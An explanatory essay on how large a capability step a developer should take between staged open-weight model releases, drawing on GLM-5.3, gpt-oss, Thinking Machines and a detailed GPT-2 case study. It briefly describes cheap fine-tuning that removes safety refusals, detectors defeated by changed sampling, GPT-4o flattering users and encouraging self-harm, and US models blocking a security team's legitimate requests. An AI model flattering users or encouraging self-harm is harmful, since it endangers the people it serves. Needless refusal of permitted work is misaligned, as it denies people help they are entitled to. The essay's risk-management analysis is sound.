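# How large a capability step to take between stages of a staged weight release

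## What staged weight release is and why the size of a step matters

In a staged weight release, a developer publishes the weights of a weaker AI model first, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to decide whether to publish a stronger one. Developers are cautious because, unlike most software companies, they cannot take back a model once they have published it in full. The method depends on successive models being similar. A developer that has watched a weak model for a year knows something about a slightly stronger one but perhaps very little about a much stronger one, so the usefulness of the wait depends on the size of the step between stages.

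### Weights and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for any input. Training sets them using a very large number of examples. GLM-5.3, a language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

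NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can adapt the model for purposes the developer did not intend, often by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The developer can no longer withdraw access or moderate use, and cannot see what users do with the model because they can run it on their own or rented machines. Removing the file from the original site does not help much once copies exist. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

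*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have released a corrected version and hoped that people would install it. This is unlikely to work for a dangerous capability, because the people exploiting it have the least reason to install the correction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow the spread of a harmful model and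 that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner, but neither measure retrieves copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often place filters around a hosted model to catch what the refusals miss. But someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and use fine-tuning to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack the methods meant to prevent such fine-tuning, the best methods withstand around several hundred steps, while an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The developer therefore has to judge a model by what it can do without its safeguards.

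A model's size offers some protection. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the modified model, which less skilled users can then download and run as is.

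### Staging by model and staging by access

A developer can stage a release in two ways. The first is by model: the developer publishes the weights of a small or weak model, waits, and then publishes those of a stronger one. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). When OpenAI published the third size, it said that malicious use of that model could change its plan for the fourth.

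A developer can also stage by access, opening up a single model gradually. A typical sequence starts with a limited interface for a few testers, moves to hosted fine-tuning, where users adapt the model on the developer's servers, and ends with the weights. Two developers did something close to this in 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, held the weights back because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. The weights went public on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

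Staging by access is attractive because the evidence comes from the same model the developer means to publish, so nobody has to extrapolate from a weaker one. Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it as a stage before releasing open weights will typically not want to restrict what users train on, because the aim is to see realistic misuse while the developer can still revoke access.

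This stage also has weaknesses. Vetted partners may not represent the public, and people may behave differently when they know that a company can watch them and close their accounts. A leak can end the stage early. Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its hosted release. The model may also change after outsiders test it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview in early October and the publication of its weights at the end of the month, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence.

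The question of step size arises in staging by model. Staging by access is relevant because it can provide evidence between weight releases and help check forecasts made from the earlier model.

### The terms of the problem

A *step* is the increase in capability or effective compute from one stage to the next. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms.

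Each step brings the released models closer to a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous capability at which a release would no longer be acceptable without further safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a single release reaches every kind of user at once and the developer keeps no controls that could limit the harm from a mistake.

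A *safety buffer* is the margin the developer keeps below the threshold to allow for measurement error and later improvement. Similarly, a lorry driver who does not fully trust the scales, and expects rain to make his load of sand heavier, might stop loading at 17 tonnes to cross a bridge that can take 20.

Both of his worries have counterparts in AI. A capability test can read too low, as scales can, because a model does not show all its abilities by default. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or letting it reason iteratively, can raise it significantly above its advertised capabilities. A developer that skips elicitation underestimates the model it is about to publish, and users who later do that work will find abilities the developer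 missed.

*Post-training* is training and tooling added after the main training run, by the developer or by later users. Its effect can be large. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and the *GLM-5.3* model card attributes every gain to post-training. Post-training is meant to improve a model, whereas elicitation is meant to find out what it can already do, though the two overlap because further training can serve both purposes.

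The last term, *marginal risk*, is the risk that a release adds beyond what already available models and tools allow. For example, a new knife shop adds very little risk to a street that already has three. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from the open-weight models already in circulation. The agency also warns against reading this test as permission to distribute an unsafe model as long as equally unsafe ones exist.

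### How much the next model may add

The central question is how much capability the next model can add before evidence from the last one no longer establishes an upper limit on the next model's risk. Suppose a developer publishes a model and after six months finds some spam but no serious attacks. If the next model is only slightly better, the developer can argue that attacks far beyond the first model's abilities are still out of reach and that the spam will get somewhat worse. If it is much better, the six months of evidence support neither claim, because the first model lacked the abilities that now matter.

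NTIA wrote in 2024 that research on models already released lends relatively little support to judgments about future releases, except to the extent that it helps determine what future models will be able to do. Staged release by model relies entirely on that exception. Even then, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the developer sees so little of what happens to downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues list the indirect signals that remain, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems and modified versions that people post publicly. If six months pass without reported harm, the model may not have been used to do harm, or the harm may have gone unnoticed.

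GLM-5.3 shows how a step can turn out larger than its maker intended. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports that the score on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, rose from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 to 84.5, so the step looks modest by that measure. On ExploitBench, a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, the score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai wrote that the cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew further than that aim required.

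Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic, a competitor, later tested both models and found that GLM-5.3 succeeded on some exploitation tasks where GLM-5.2 never had. Even a complete record of how people used GLM-5.2 could not have included misuse of an ability that GLM-5.2 did not show, and Z.ai was instead alerted by the new model itself.

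A large gain on a benchmark does not necessarily mean that a model can cause serious harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government institutes tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and that it did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Z.ai's table gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 on the same benchmark. The two evaluations may differ in set-up, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can have a middling average without reaching the most severe outcome on any task. This is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about the step after it, because the average does not indicate the score at which that outcome begins to appear.

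Large steps leave a developer guessing, but very small steps also cause problems. Each stage takes time. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. A developer that takes eight steps and watches for three months after each will need two years to finish. If each model is barely better than the one before, the differences may be smaller than the error in the tests, and the developer will mostly observe what it already knew.

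Other developers keep releasing models while a careful developer waits between stages. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models lag only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in capability. Over two years, rivals could well release everything the careful developer was holding back, and its remaining stages would then protect nobody. Delay also keeps models from people with good uses for them. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help.

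A small step does not guarantee a small risk either. Tse and colleagues caution that slight increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a substantial total, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. A developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor can cross a threshold even though no single step looked too large.

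## What can be tested before release and what must be inferred from the last stage

A developer can test its next model directly once the model is trained. If those tests were enough, the developer would have little reason to care what happened to a smaller model, and the size of the step between releases would hardly matter.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models directly before release, and the results did not depend on observing an earlier release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the larger model against the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on dangerous capabilities. As trained, the model did not reach the framework's "High" level in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the model for harm in biology and chemistry and in cyber attacks, and the fine-tuned model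 still fell short of High. On most of the biological tests, at least one open model that was already available came close to matching it.

Casper and colleagues point out that it is impractical to test every attack, because even ordinary fine-tuning attacks vary in their data, length and training method, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Users can also merge two models, prune parts of one, or train one model on another's output. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* has since described a similar test of the company's Inkling models.

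Still, an imperfect test of the model itself is usually a better guide to its abilities than the history of a weaker model. The objection is therefore right about capability, but capability only partly determines the harm.

### Capability, conversion into harm, and defences

The harm that follows a release depends on three quantities. The first is the model's *capability*, meaning what it can do with its safeguards removed and with competent elicitation. The second is *conversion*, meaning how readily real users turn that capability into harm. Conversion depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they have the money, equipment and patience that the model cannot supply, and whether they find it more convenient than their current methods. The third is the strength of society's *defences*, such as how quickly companies patch their software and how often banks catch fraudulent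 payments.

Before release, a developer can only partly study how a model's capabilities would lead to harm. Thinking Machines tests whether its models can put dangerous knowledge to use in realistic settings, and calls safety testing an imperfect but essential proxy for what a model can do in the world. But hired testers follow a plan, while criminals work by trial and error. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A laboratory test could have shown that the original generators were capable of this after modification, but not how many people would make and share the modified copies.

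Defences, too, can be only partly tested before release. Exercises and early access for security teams help, but the full test comes when real attackers have the model, and it covers only the level of capability that the developer has released. If defences hold for a year at that level, that is some evidence that they will keep holding there, but much weaker evidence that they will hold against a more capable model.

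The developer therefore has to infer conversion and defences partly from the last stage, however well it tests the next model. It has to forecast capability only if it fixes the release schedule before the next model exists. For example, if it announces in January that in July it will publish a model with four times the effective compute, and it has not yet trained that model, it has nothing to test when it makes the announcement. By contrast, OpenAI had already trained every size of GPT-2 when it began releasing them. According to the forum post *Staged release*, which quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-2, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes in May 2019 while still withholding the two largest. It could already test those two, but it needed time to learn about their likely misuse.

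A developer without a fixed schedule can train first, test and then decide. This avoids having to forecast the model's capabilities, but it can be expensive. If the tests show that the new model is far beyond the last one, the developer has paid for a model it cannot yet publish and must either wait or train an intermediate model. A forecast made before training would have let it choose a smaller model.

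The case for learning from each release also depends on the size of the step to the next one. The blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI contrasts two views of progress. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, whereas if it comes in one great jump, they can only rehearse for the jump. OpenAI attributes its early caution over GPT-2 to the second view. But a single developer partly chooses how continuous its own progress is. A company that goes straight from a small model to a very large one makes a jump even if the field as a whole is moving smoothly.

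### Whether good testing makes staging superfluous

*Staged release* takes a sceptical view of the whole practice, at least for closed models. Its author observes that new releases rarely advance the frontier by much and sees little need to smooth out jumps that are already small. The post then lists what a developer would have to do well for staging to seem superfluous:

- evaluate the model in a way that draws out any dangerous capabilities;
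- keep a safety buffer in case the evaluation misses something;
- make the model robust against users who try to get round its safeguards;
- monitor users' requests and fine-tuning data for misuse.

The author's impression was that no company did all of this very well, and that staging matters more for companies that are bad at assessing risk before a release and preventing misuse after it.

Only part of the list applies to open weights. The developer can still evaluate the model, provided it tests versions without safeguards, and keep a buffer. But it cannot rely on robustness, because users can train the safeguards away, and it cannot monitor requests that never reach its servers. Even the most careful developer of open weights is therefore in the position of a company that is bad at preventing misuse, and the post considers staging more important for such companies. A commenter on the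 post adds that staging matters so much for open models because it implies not publishing the weights immediately.

Staging by model is more necessary when the weights are open, but it may not fill the gap. With a closed model, the developer can notice a problem among its first users and fix it before admitting more. Once the weights are public, the developer notices less and can use what it notices only to decide about the next model.

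Small steps help even if the developer observes nothing between stages. If tests miss a dangerous ability, a model that is truly close to its predecessor will probably exceed that predecessor by only a limited amount, which limits the size of the mistake. This is only a tendency, as GLM-5.3's sudden gain in exploiting security flaws showed.

The post's remark about small jumps carries over better. It calls for staging only when a model is plausibly better at some misuse-related task than anything already released. A developer learns little from staging a model that is no more dangerous than several already available for download, because those releases have in effect tested the risk. This argument weakens as open models approach a dangerous level. The author expected staging to matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and thought that models had not yet shown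 the warning signs. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. The small size of past jumps gives a developer little assurance that releasing weights near that level is safe.

### What silence after a release proves

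Suppose a developer publishes a model, watches for three months and detects no serious incident. A short calculation gives the most it can conclude.

Let *r* be the true number of incidents per month, *T* the number of months of watching, and *d* the share of incidents that the developer detects. It should then expect to detect *r* × *d* × *T* incidents. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of detecting none is

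e^(−*rdT*).

To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance to 5% and solve for *r*. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the answer is

*r* ≈ 3/(*dT*).

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting no incidents. If the developer detects half of all incidents (*d* = 0.5) and has detected none in three months (*T* = 3), the bound is 3/1.5, or 2 incidents a month, so the developer still cannot rule out that rate.

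Now suppose that the next model would multiply the rate of incidents by *m*. The bound for that model is

3*m*/(*dT*).

If *m* is 2, the bound rises from 2 incidents a month to 4. The table below shows how the bound changes under other assumptions. In the last row, misuse takes two months to prepare, so only one of the three months counts.

| Months watched | Share detected | Bound for the released model | Bound for the next model if *m* = 2 |
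|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 a month | 4 a month |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 a month | 2 a month |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 a month | 20 a month |
| 3, with a two-month delay | 0.5 | 6 a month | 12 a month |

Delay matters because some misuse develops slowly. A spammer can start on the day of the release, but someone planning a complicated intrusion may need months to adapt the model, build tools around it and find a target. If this preparation takes longer than the developer's monitoring period, an absence of reports puts no upper limit on the rate of that kind of misuse. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, since misuse may grow as people learn what a model is good for. The developer seldom knows *d*, which is probably lowest for skilled attackers, who have the means and motive to stay hidden.

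The bound is most useful for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, and nearly useless for catastrophes. A developer that detects half of all incidents would have to watch for 60 years without detecting a catastrophic one to show, from that alone, that they happen less than once in ten years. Raising *d* to 1, which is plausible for an event that nobody could miss, would still require 30 years. To argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe, the developer instead needs evidence that the model lacks the necessary abilities or that defences would stop the attempt.

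The hardest number to obtain is *m*. The developer cannot measure it from what happens after the first release, because it concerns a model that nobody outside the company has used. It includes the effects of greater capability and of greater convenience, which may bring in people who found the first model too much trouble. A developer who takes a small step is trying to keep *m* small. If the next model is only slightly more capable, the developer has some reason to think that *m* is nearer 2 than 200, although a small gain can matter a great deal if it supplies the last missing part of an attack.

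Sometimes a multiplier is the wrong way to describe the change between models, as with the exploitation tasks where GLM-5.3 succeeded and GLM-5.2 never had. If the first model causes no incidents of a certain kind because it cannot do the task, its true rate is zero, so any multiplier will predict zero incidents for the next model, even though that model may cause many. Before applying the formula, the developer needs to check by direct testing that the new model does the same sorts of things as the old one, only better or more often.

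### How engineers carry evidence across a change

Safety engineers have faced a similar problem with aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a successful type of aircraft may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might include only about 1,000. No feasible test programme could show that the type will fly its whole lifetime without failure. Instead, authorities can ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

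Aviation is a more favourable setting for staging than the release of model weights. The aircraft stays the same from one period to the next and only the number of flights grows, whereas a staged weight release introduces a stronger model at each stage. The authorities can also ground a fleet after a bad month, but a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

Research on self-driving cars deals with changes to the system itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of driving without failure for a limited period ahead. It also describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses safe driving before a software change as evidence of safety after it. This argument requires assuming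 that the change was an improvement.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a car moves from an old driving environment to a new one. The calculation starts from 80% confidence in the car's safety and includes an assumption linking the two environments. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment and none in the old, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to about 89.9%. Further evidence from the old environment adds less and less, up to a ceiling that depends on the starting assumptions as well as the amount of evidence. Trials in the new environment raise confidence more than trials in the old one.

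A developer of open weights can expect the same pattern. Watching the old model for longer helps at first, but it cannot make up for not knowing how the old model relates to the new one. The developer's case is also harder than the example, which assumes that the new environment is gentler, with adverse scenarios making up 9% of the total compared with 14% in the old one. A stronger model is likely to be more useful to people who want to misuse it, so the developer cannot assume an improvement and has to argue that things will get worse by no more than a factor of *m*. Direct tests of the new model are the best evidence for that factor, and the old model's record supplies the rate it multiplies.

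### Thinking Machines' access stages

In 2026, Thinking Machines proposed a scheme that would gather some of this evidence before the weights are public. Access to a model would begin with an API for a limited group, widen to monitored use by the general public, and eventually reach open weights. Hosted fine-tuning, which the company sells through a service called Tinker, would come between the API and the weights. A model would not advance automatically and might never reach the last stage.

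Early access gives defenders time to find weaknesses, patch their systems and anticipate misuse. Thinking Machines compares this to the private warning that software makers receive before a researcher publishes a flaw. Fine-tuning access then lets vetted defenders build tools that detect and block attacks. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

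Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internals. They can look for new safety methods and find out how far the model's dangerous capabilities extend. Finally, the public gets monitored access so that the company can assess how people might misuse the model once the controls are removed.

The researchers' work improves the measurement of capability. The defenders' work strengthens defences as well as revealing their weak points, so waiting can make a release safer even if the developer learns nothing from it. Only monitored public access offers much evidence about conversion, and the people it covers know that the company can watch them. Thinking Machines also expects to keep guardrails during hosted fine-tuning, which protects the public but hides some of the misuse that an unrestricted service would reveal.

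The company acknowledges a further tension in the scheme. Defenders learn by working with capable models, but widening access at each stage also lets in more people who might misuse them. Moving slowly limits this risk, but if the stages take too long, defenders will be practising against a model that others have already surpassed.

Thinking Machines says that access should widen only when the evidence supports it, but it has not defined what evidence would be enough. It leaves open how uncertainty should affect the decision, what change in capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it publishes the more detailed framework it has promised, outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed its own rule. A usable standard for the monitored stage would need at least a tolerable rate of incidents, a monitoring period, an estimate of the share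 of incidents detected, and a limit on *m*.

Thinking Machines applied the scheme to its next generation of models in November. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that, by the company's account, far surpassed its predecessors on a general index of capability. Customers could use and fine-tune it on Tinker from 5 November. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished their work.

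A week of hosted use can reveal an obvious fault, but it is weak evidence about rates of misuse. Even if the company detected every incident, seven days without one would leave an upper bound of three a week, or about 13 a month, and only for hosted use. Releasing the weights doesn't change the model, but *m* may still be well above 1, because more people can use it and nobody can revoke their access. The company made completing outside safety testing its condition for publishing, but that testing is mainly evidence about the model itself.

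## The GPT-2 release: how well each stage predicted the next

The release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an unusually well-documented case of staging by model. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI withheld the larger versions at first because it feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the four stages and the research that went with them. The table gives each model's size in parameters, or weights.

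| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Step from the previous size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | The first version of the report |
| November | 1,558 million (usually given as 1.5 billion) | 2.0 times | An updated report and a better detector |

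The largest model is 12.6 times the size of the smallest. Because all four existed before the first release, OpenAI never had to guess what the next one could do. By August, OpenAI had arranged for four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, to study the 774M model and the still unreleased 1.5B model. Much of the evidence behind the last release therefore came from direct tests of the 1.5B model. But because the researchers tested several sizes in the same way, their results also show how wrong predictions based only on the smaller models would have been.

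### Whether readers believed the text

In October 2019, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch compared how credible people found news stories written by the three larger models. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and unfinished sentences, but nobody picked out the better stories. For each model, about 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

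The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91, so the first step added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. In its November announcement, OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the largest model.

That conclusion rests on a noisy measurement. The gain of 0.19 was not statistically significant, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance between two equally credible models. Reliability statistics in the *Appendix* (2020) to the published study imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 points among readers of the same model. With 200 readers per model, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to +0.6. The true gain could therefore have been zero or nearly as large as the previous one.

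If the true gain was 0.19, a study of this size had only about a one in six chance of finding it significant. Kreps and McCain would have needed about 1,600 readers per model for an 80% chance. They expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. Chance could also have produced the apparent slowdown from a gain of 0.65 to one of 0.19.

Suppose an analyst in 2019 had seen only the scores of the 355M and 774M models and assumed that each further doubling in size would add the same amount. They would have forecast a credibility score of 7.3 for the 1.5B model. The actual score was 6.91, about 0.4 lower, but sampling error alone gave the forecast a margin of about 0.6 either way. The analyst therefore could not have determined from the survey whether credibility was still rising at the same rate or had stopped rising.

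Averages also matter less if the person misusing the model can choose what to publish. Nineteen readers gave the 1.5B model's story a perfect score on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model's. Another 19 gave the 1.5B model's story an overall score of 9, compared with another 14 for the 774M model's. Kreps and McCain concluded that the largest model's advantage came more from its best stories than from its typical ones. These counts are too small to establish that advantage, but they are a reason not to judge the step by the mean alone.

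In an earlier survey of hand-picked stories, readers found those from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time and those from the 774M and 1.5B models about 75% of the time, close to the rate for the real article. One story from the 774M model outscored both the real article and the 1.5B model's stories. Solaiman and colleagues at first reported that the 774M model occasionally beat the 1.5B model in quality, then added a note that later work had found the 1.5B model generally better. A developer relying only on the first results would have estimated the capability gain from 774M to 1.5B at about zero.

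Credibility is also a weak measure because it can level off while the model keeps improving. Kreps and McCain found that accuracy varied more between the models than believability did, but that readers cared more about believability and often explained away mistakes. Other tests showed no sign of a ceiling. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* reports that the company's own GPT-2-style models predicted the last word of a passage with 46% accuracy at 355 million parameters, 62% at 2.5 billion and 67% at 8.3 billion. NVIDIA used different training data, so its scores cannot fill in the missing points on the Cornell scale, but they make it unlikely that models of this kind had stopped improving at 774 million parameters.

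Credible text also does not necessarily cause harm. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, report that reading generated stories did little to change people's opinions on policy, although most could not tell the stories from human writing. The survey measures part of what a propagandist needs, but it is weaker evidence of what the propagandist would achieve. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had given the researchers early access to the models under a non-disclosure agreement.

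OpenAI drew different conclusions from this research in August and November. In August it compared GPT-2 with human journalism. In one group of readers, 72% had judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it compared the largest model with the one already public and became less cautious. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a developer relying on the second can approve one release after another while the text becomes steadily more convincing.

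Solaiman and colleagues also compared the two largest models for bias by reading at least 100 outputs for each prompt. They found no significant differences in how the models treated gender, race or religion. When given a sentence in Bangla, the 1.5B model replied in Bangla or a related language more often than the 774M model did, though much of the Bangla was gibberish. Results from the 774M model were a good guide to most of what they checked in the 1.5B model, but not to its emerging ability to reply in Bangla.

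### Detectors built for an earlier stage

Website operators who want to filter out generated text can train a detector on samples from a public model. If the next model writes differently enough, the detector will miss more of its text. OpenAI measured this drop in detection, and the results are the clearest evidence from the GPT-2 release on how large the steps between stages should be.

OpenAI's researchers trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from human writing. They made one detector for each of the four sizes of GPT-2 and tested each detector on output from all four. They repeated this for three ways of generating text. The figures below are for *nucleus sampling*, which produced the text that was hardest to classify. In this method, the program picks each next word from the smallest group of likely candidates whose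 combined probability reaches a set level.

The table shows how the detector trained on the smallest model performed on all four models. Each test used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones. The detector made 70 mistakes on the smallest model, so at most 70 were false alarms about human texts. If every test used the same human texts, the false alarms were also the same, and the other mistakes were generated texts that the detector missed. The last column is derived from this.

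| Model that wrote the text | Size relative to 124M | Accuracy | Error rate | Generated texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | at most 1.4% |
| 355M | 2.9 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 5–7% |
| 774M | 6.2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 17–18% |
| 1.5B | 12.6 | 79.3% | 20.7% | 40–41% |

With an accuracy of 79.3%, the detector would have missed two in every five texts from the largest model. Its error rate was about 30 times its rate on the model it was trained for.

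The detector's error rate also rose faster at the last step. Extending the rise between the 355M and 774M models by another doubling in size would have predicted an error rate of about 14% for the 1.5B model, but the actual rate was almost 21%. This last doubling looked minor in the credibility survey but sharply raised the detector's error rate, so whether the step was small depended on what the developer measured.

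A detector trained on the model from one stage earlier was much more accurate. The detector trained on the 774M model was right 97.9% of the time on that model's text and 95.7% of the time on text from the 1.5B model. A detector trained on the 1.5B model itself reached only 96.0% on the same text. A website operator who had updated the detector in August would have lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy when the largest model came out in November, while one still using a detector trained on February's model would have lost nearly 17. This supports small steps, provided that defenders update their tools between stages.

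OpenAI also helped defenders prepare for a large step by publishing sample texts from the largest model in May. This gave them six months to train detectors on its output before anyone could download the model. Publishing samples is much less risky than publishing weights, and it spares defenders from having to extrapolate from smaller models. Samples cannot prepare them for everything, because people with the weights can generate text in ways the samples do not cover.

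The detectors' accuracy depended heavily on how the text was sampled. A detector trained on text from the 1.5B model, with each word chosen from the 40 most likely candidates, was about 99% accurate on other text generated the same way. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when the same model chose among all words according to their probabilities. A user can make this change quickly without a larger model, and it reduced accuracy more than a twelvefold increase in model size did. Training on nucleus-sampled text made the detectors far more robust to such changes.

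Fine-tuning also made detection harder. OpenAI tried a simpler method, which used GPT-2 itself to judge how probable a text was. It was right in 83% to 85% of cases, but this fell to 76% when the generating model was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that Grover, a detector from another laboratory, recognised far less of the output. But Salesforce's *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* reports that a detector trained on GPT-2 worked relatively well on text from CTRL, the company's own model, so a change of developer did not necessarily matter more than a change of settings.

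Even the best of these detectors was not accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are generated, and its detector classifies 96% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,600 generated posts and wrongly flag 39,600 human ones, so people will have written about four out of five flagged posts. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment and other signals, such as how fast an account posts. The transfer results show how quickly one defence can weaken, but not that harm would have risen at the same rate.

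### What the monitoring found and missed

OpenAI could have run its surveys and detector tests without releasing anything, but the public stages let it see what people did with the models. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials.

Solaiman and colleagues divide the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: those with little skill, those able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and advanced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. In the first two groups they found talk of misuse but little action. The talk had declined by the May release, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Some people built programs that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, which malicious groups also use, but OpenAI saw minimal immediate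 risk from these programs. By November OpenAI had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing code to do either.

OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than it had thought. It could learn this only by releasing a model, and the finding was relevant to the next decision. But OpenAI could see little of what the third group was doing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such groups are hard to observe and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. As the zero-incident bound implies, when a developer almost never detects a group's activities, detecting none provides very little evidence about what that group is doing.

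The monitoring also missed unskilled uses. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) describes an experiment on a US government site that was collecting comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on earlier public comments and had a program submit the results between 26 and 30 October 2019. The site accepted 1,001 generated comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 it received. Weiss then withdrew them. In a follow-up survey, 108 people who had practised on easier examples identified the generated comments correctly 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

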